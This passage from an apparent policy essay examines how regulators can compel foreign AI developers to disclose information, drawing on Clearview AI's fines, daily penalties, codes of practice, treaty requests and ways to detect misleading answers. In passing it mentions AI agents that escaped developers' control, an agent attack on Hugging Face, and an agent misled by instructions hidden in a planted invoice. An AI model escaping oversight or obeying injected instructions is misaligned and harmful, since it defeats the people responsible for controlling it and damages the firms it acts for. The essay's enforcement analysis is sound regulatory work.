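The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 but had apparently not ruled by early December. Clearview denies that it monitors anybody, that its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). If Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal, which will have to decide whether the fine was justified. No tribunal has decided that yet, more than four years after the fine.

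It is unclear why Clearview fought in Britain and almost nowhere else. Biometric Update reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company told the court that deleting the data would put it out of business. But Clearview could presumably ignore a British order as it ignored the French one, and a win for the British regulator wouldn't make the fine easier to collect in America. Perhaps Clearview thought it could win, as it did at first. A favourable judgment would also be useful to show to customers and other courts.

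Clearview's case does not show that frontier developers can ignore regulators too. Clearview had almost no European business to lose, and obeying the orders was unusually burdensome because they required it to delete part of its product. A request for documents is much less burdensome. The closest comparison among AI developers is Birch.

### What regulators can do about it

Even when a company has property within a state's reach, collecting a fine can take years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies through their Irish subsidiaries, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay. The Commission may still collect much of the money, but a company that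 can put off payment for five years has less reason to fear a fine.

Requiring a provider to appoint a representative hardly changes p, because the fines still fall on the provider. The requirement also depends on the provider's cooperation. When Clearview failed to appoint a representative, the Dutch authority could only add that to its list of violations.

Personal liability is more promising because it affects the people who make the decision. A manager who ignores a fine on the company may comply if he could be fined himself. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors, on the theory that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and choose not to. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison. Neither step would have much effect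 on managers who stay in the United States. Threatening managers also makes the home government more likely to side with the company, as the American government did with X. Regulators should reserve personal liability for executives who knowingly refuse or lie, and should not apply it to engineers.

Daily penalties are supposed to stop a company from paying one fine and continuing to refuse. They work on Alder because the Commission could probably collect the growing sum. They don't work on Birch, because a larger F multiplied by a p of almost zero is still almost zero. Regulators also tend to cap daily penalties, and once a company reaches the cap, further refusal adds nothing to what it owes. The Dutch orders could add at most €5.1 million to Clearview's fine, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. 4chan, which has not paid its British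 fines, reached its cap in 60 days.

A state can block a service even if the company won't pay or cooperate. Malaysia and Indonesia got promises of safeguards for Grok by blocking it, but Italy got very little information from DeepSeek. Blocking also has little effect on model weights that people have already downloaded.

A regulator can instead put pressure on the company's customers. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal and could lead to penalties. Those organisations have bank accounts in the Netherlands, so the threat is more believable than a fine on Clearview. A could similarly forbid its firms to buy new licences for the agent until the developer explains the incident, while letting existing customers continue under supervision. That would cost the developer future sales without cutting off the firms that depend on the product, though the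 same ban would be useless against Birch.

The EU also rewards developers that sign its voluntary code of practice, which describes how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, as Christoph noted, but Meta has not. In its guidelines, the European Commission promises to trust signatories more, and tells other developers to expect more requests and to supply more detail. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

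In the model, signing the code makes future disclosure less burdensome, and a signatory that refuses a request risks losing that benefit. The benefit is real but rather vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and still received detailed questions about their escaped agents. It was right to question them, because if signatories remained trusted after such incidents without being questioned, the code would become a way to avoid supervision. A promise of fewer requests has no value to Birch, which can ignore them anyway.

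### Who decides on a treaty request

A treaty request changes nearly every term in the model. The developer faces its own country's courts, so p is close to 1. H is usually zero, because home law now requires the developer to answer. A court order also protects the developer against customers who complain about the disclosure, so few developers would defy one.

At home in the United States, Clearview couldn't treat plaintiffs the way it treated the French authority, and it negotiated a settlement of their privacy claims. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, so Clearview still has to deal with the claims. The court rejected the deal partly because its benefits were "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

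The important decision therefore comes earlier, when B's government chooses whether and how soon to act on the request. Helping A takes up lawyers who could be working on B's own cases, and it may hurt a company that B considers important. But B can expect help with its own requests in return, and it may also want the crime punished. These considerations probably explain why the American government treated France's requests about Mohamed Amra and about X so differently.

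A can't fine B for refusing. It can complain or answer B's requests more slowly, but slower answers are a weak threat if B seldom sends requests. A small country may do better to show B how B would benefit from helping. In the case of the planted invoice, A could point out that the same hidden text might damage American firms next.

The developer can also try to influence its government, for example by quietly warning officials that the evidence would reveal secrets to a competitor. A's prosecutors might never learn why their request has stalled. They should make the request narrow and offer to keep sensitive material confidential, to give the developer less to complain about.

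The requested government also decides whether to apply the few treaty exceptions to the rule against collecting foreign penalties. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, a number of MLATs allow fines to be enforced, and an American statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce certain foreign confiscation orders. The Attorney General acts only if that would serve the interest of justice. A regulator's fine for an unanswered letter would probably not qualify under either the treaties or the statute.

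### Late, selective and misleading answers

A developer can avoid both full disclosure and open refusal by sending a reassuring summary that omits the most damaging information. It still appears cooperative, and it avoids most of the harm that full disclosure would cause it.

The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for a misleading answer as for no answer. This is a problem because the Commission always notices a refusal but may not notice a lie. Suppose it would catch one misleading answer in four. The fine for misleading it must then be at least four times the fine for refusing, or a company with something to hide will prefer to lie. Alder's maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so the Commission should fine it no more than €300 million for an open refusal.

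Catching more than one in four would be better still. A's regulator has an advantage because the agent changed records that belong to the firms. It should collect the firms' own database histories before it sees the developer's logs. If the histories show that the agent made 400 changes and the logs show only 310, the regulator should ask for an explanation of the missing 90 before accusing anyone, since a crash or a wrongly set clock could have caused the gap. The Commission could similarly compare OpenAI's account of the July attack with the records of Hugging Face, the target.

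Regulators can also use a company's sales material as evidence against it. Clearview argues in court that it doesn't monitor behaviour, but the Information Commissioner's lawyers pointed to promotional material offering "intelligence about human activities and behavioral trends". Similarly, a developer will find it hard to deny to a regulator that it has logs if its marketing says its agent records every step.

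To catch selective answers, the regulator should ask how the company searched for documents, what it found and what it is withholding. A list of withheld documents gives the company's secrets some protection, and an omission from the list is easier to prove than a misleading tone. The regulator can also include a few questions whose answers it already knows. It should ask a named executive to sign the reply, which makes it harder for the company to blame a misunderstanding between departments.

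If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, a late reply can do as much harm as a false one, because by the fifth week the developer can truthfully say it no longer has them. The regulator should therefore ask when each deletion took place and who could have stopped it. Deletion before the notice arrived may be routine, but it is much harder to excuse afterwards, especially if the notice asked the developer to preserve the logs.

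Testing the agent can expose some false answers. If the developer says its agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices, A's experts can send the agent an invoice that contains some. They need the version that was running at the time, because the developer may have fixed the weakness since. An agent may also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a few harmless results don't prove the developer's answer was true.

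Lying is riskier for a developer in response to a treaty request than to a foreign regulator's direct demand, because it would be deceiving its own country's courts and investigators. But the court order covers only what the request described, and the developer has no duty to mention a more revealing document that falls outside it. A regulator that notices something missing can write again the same day, while a prosecutor may have to send a second treaty request and wait several more months.
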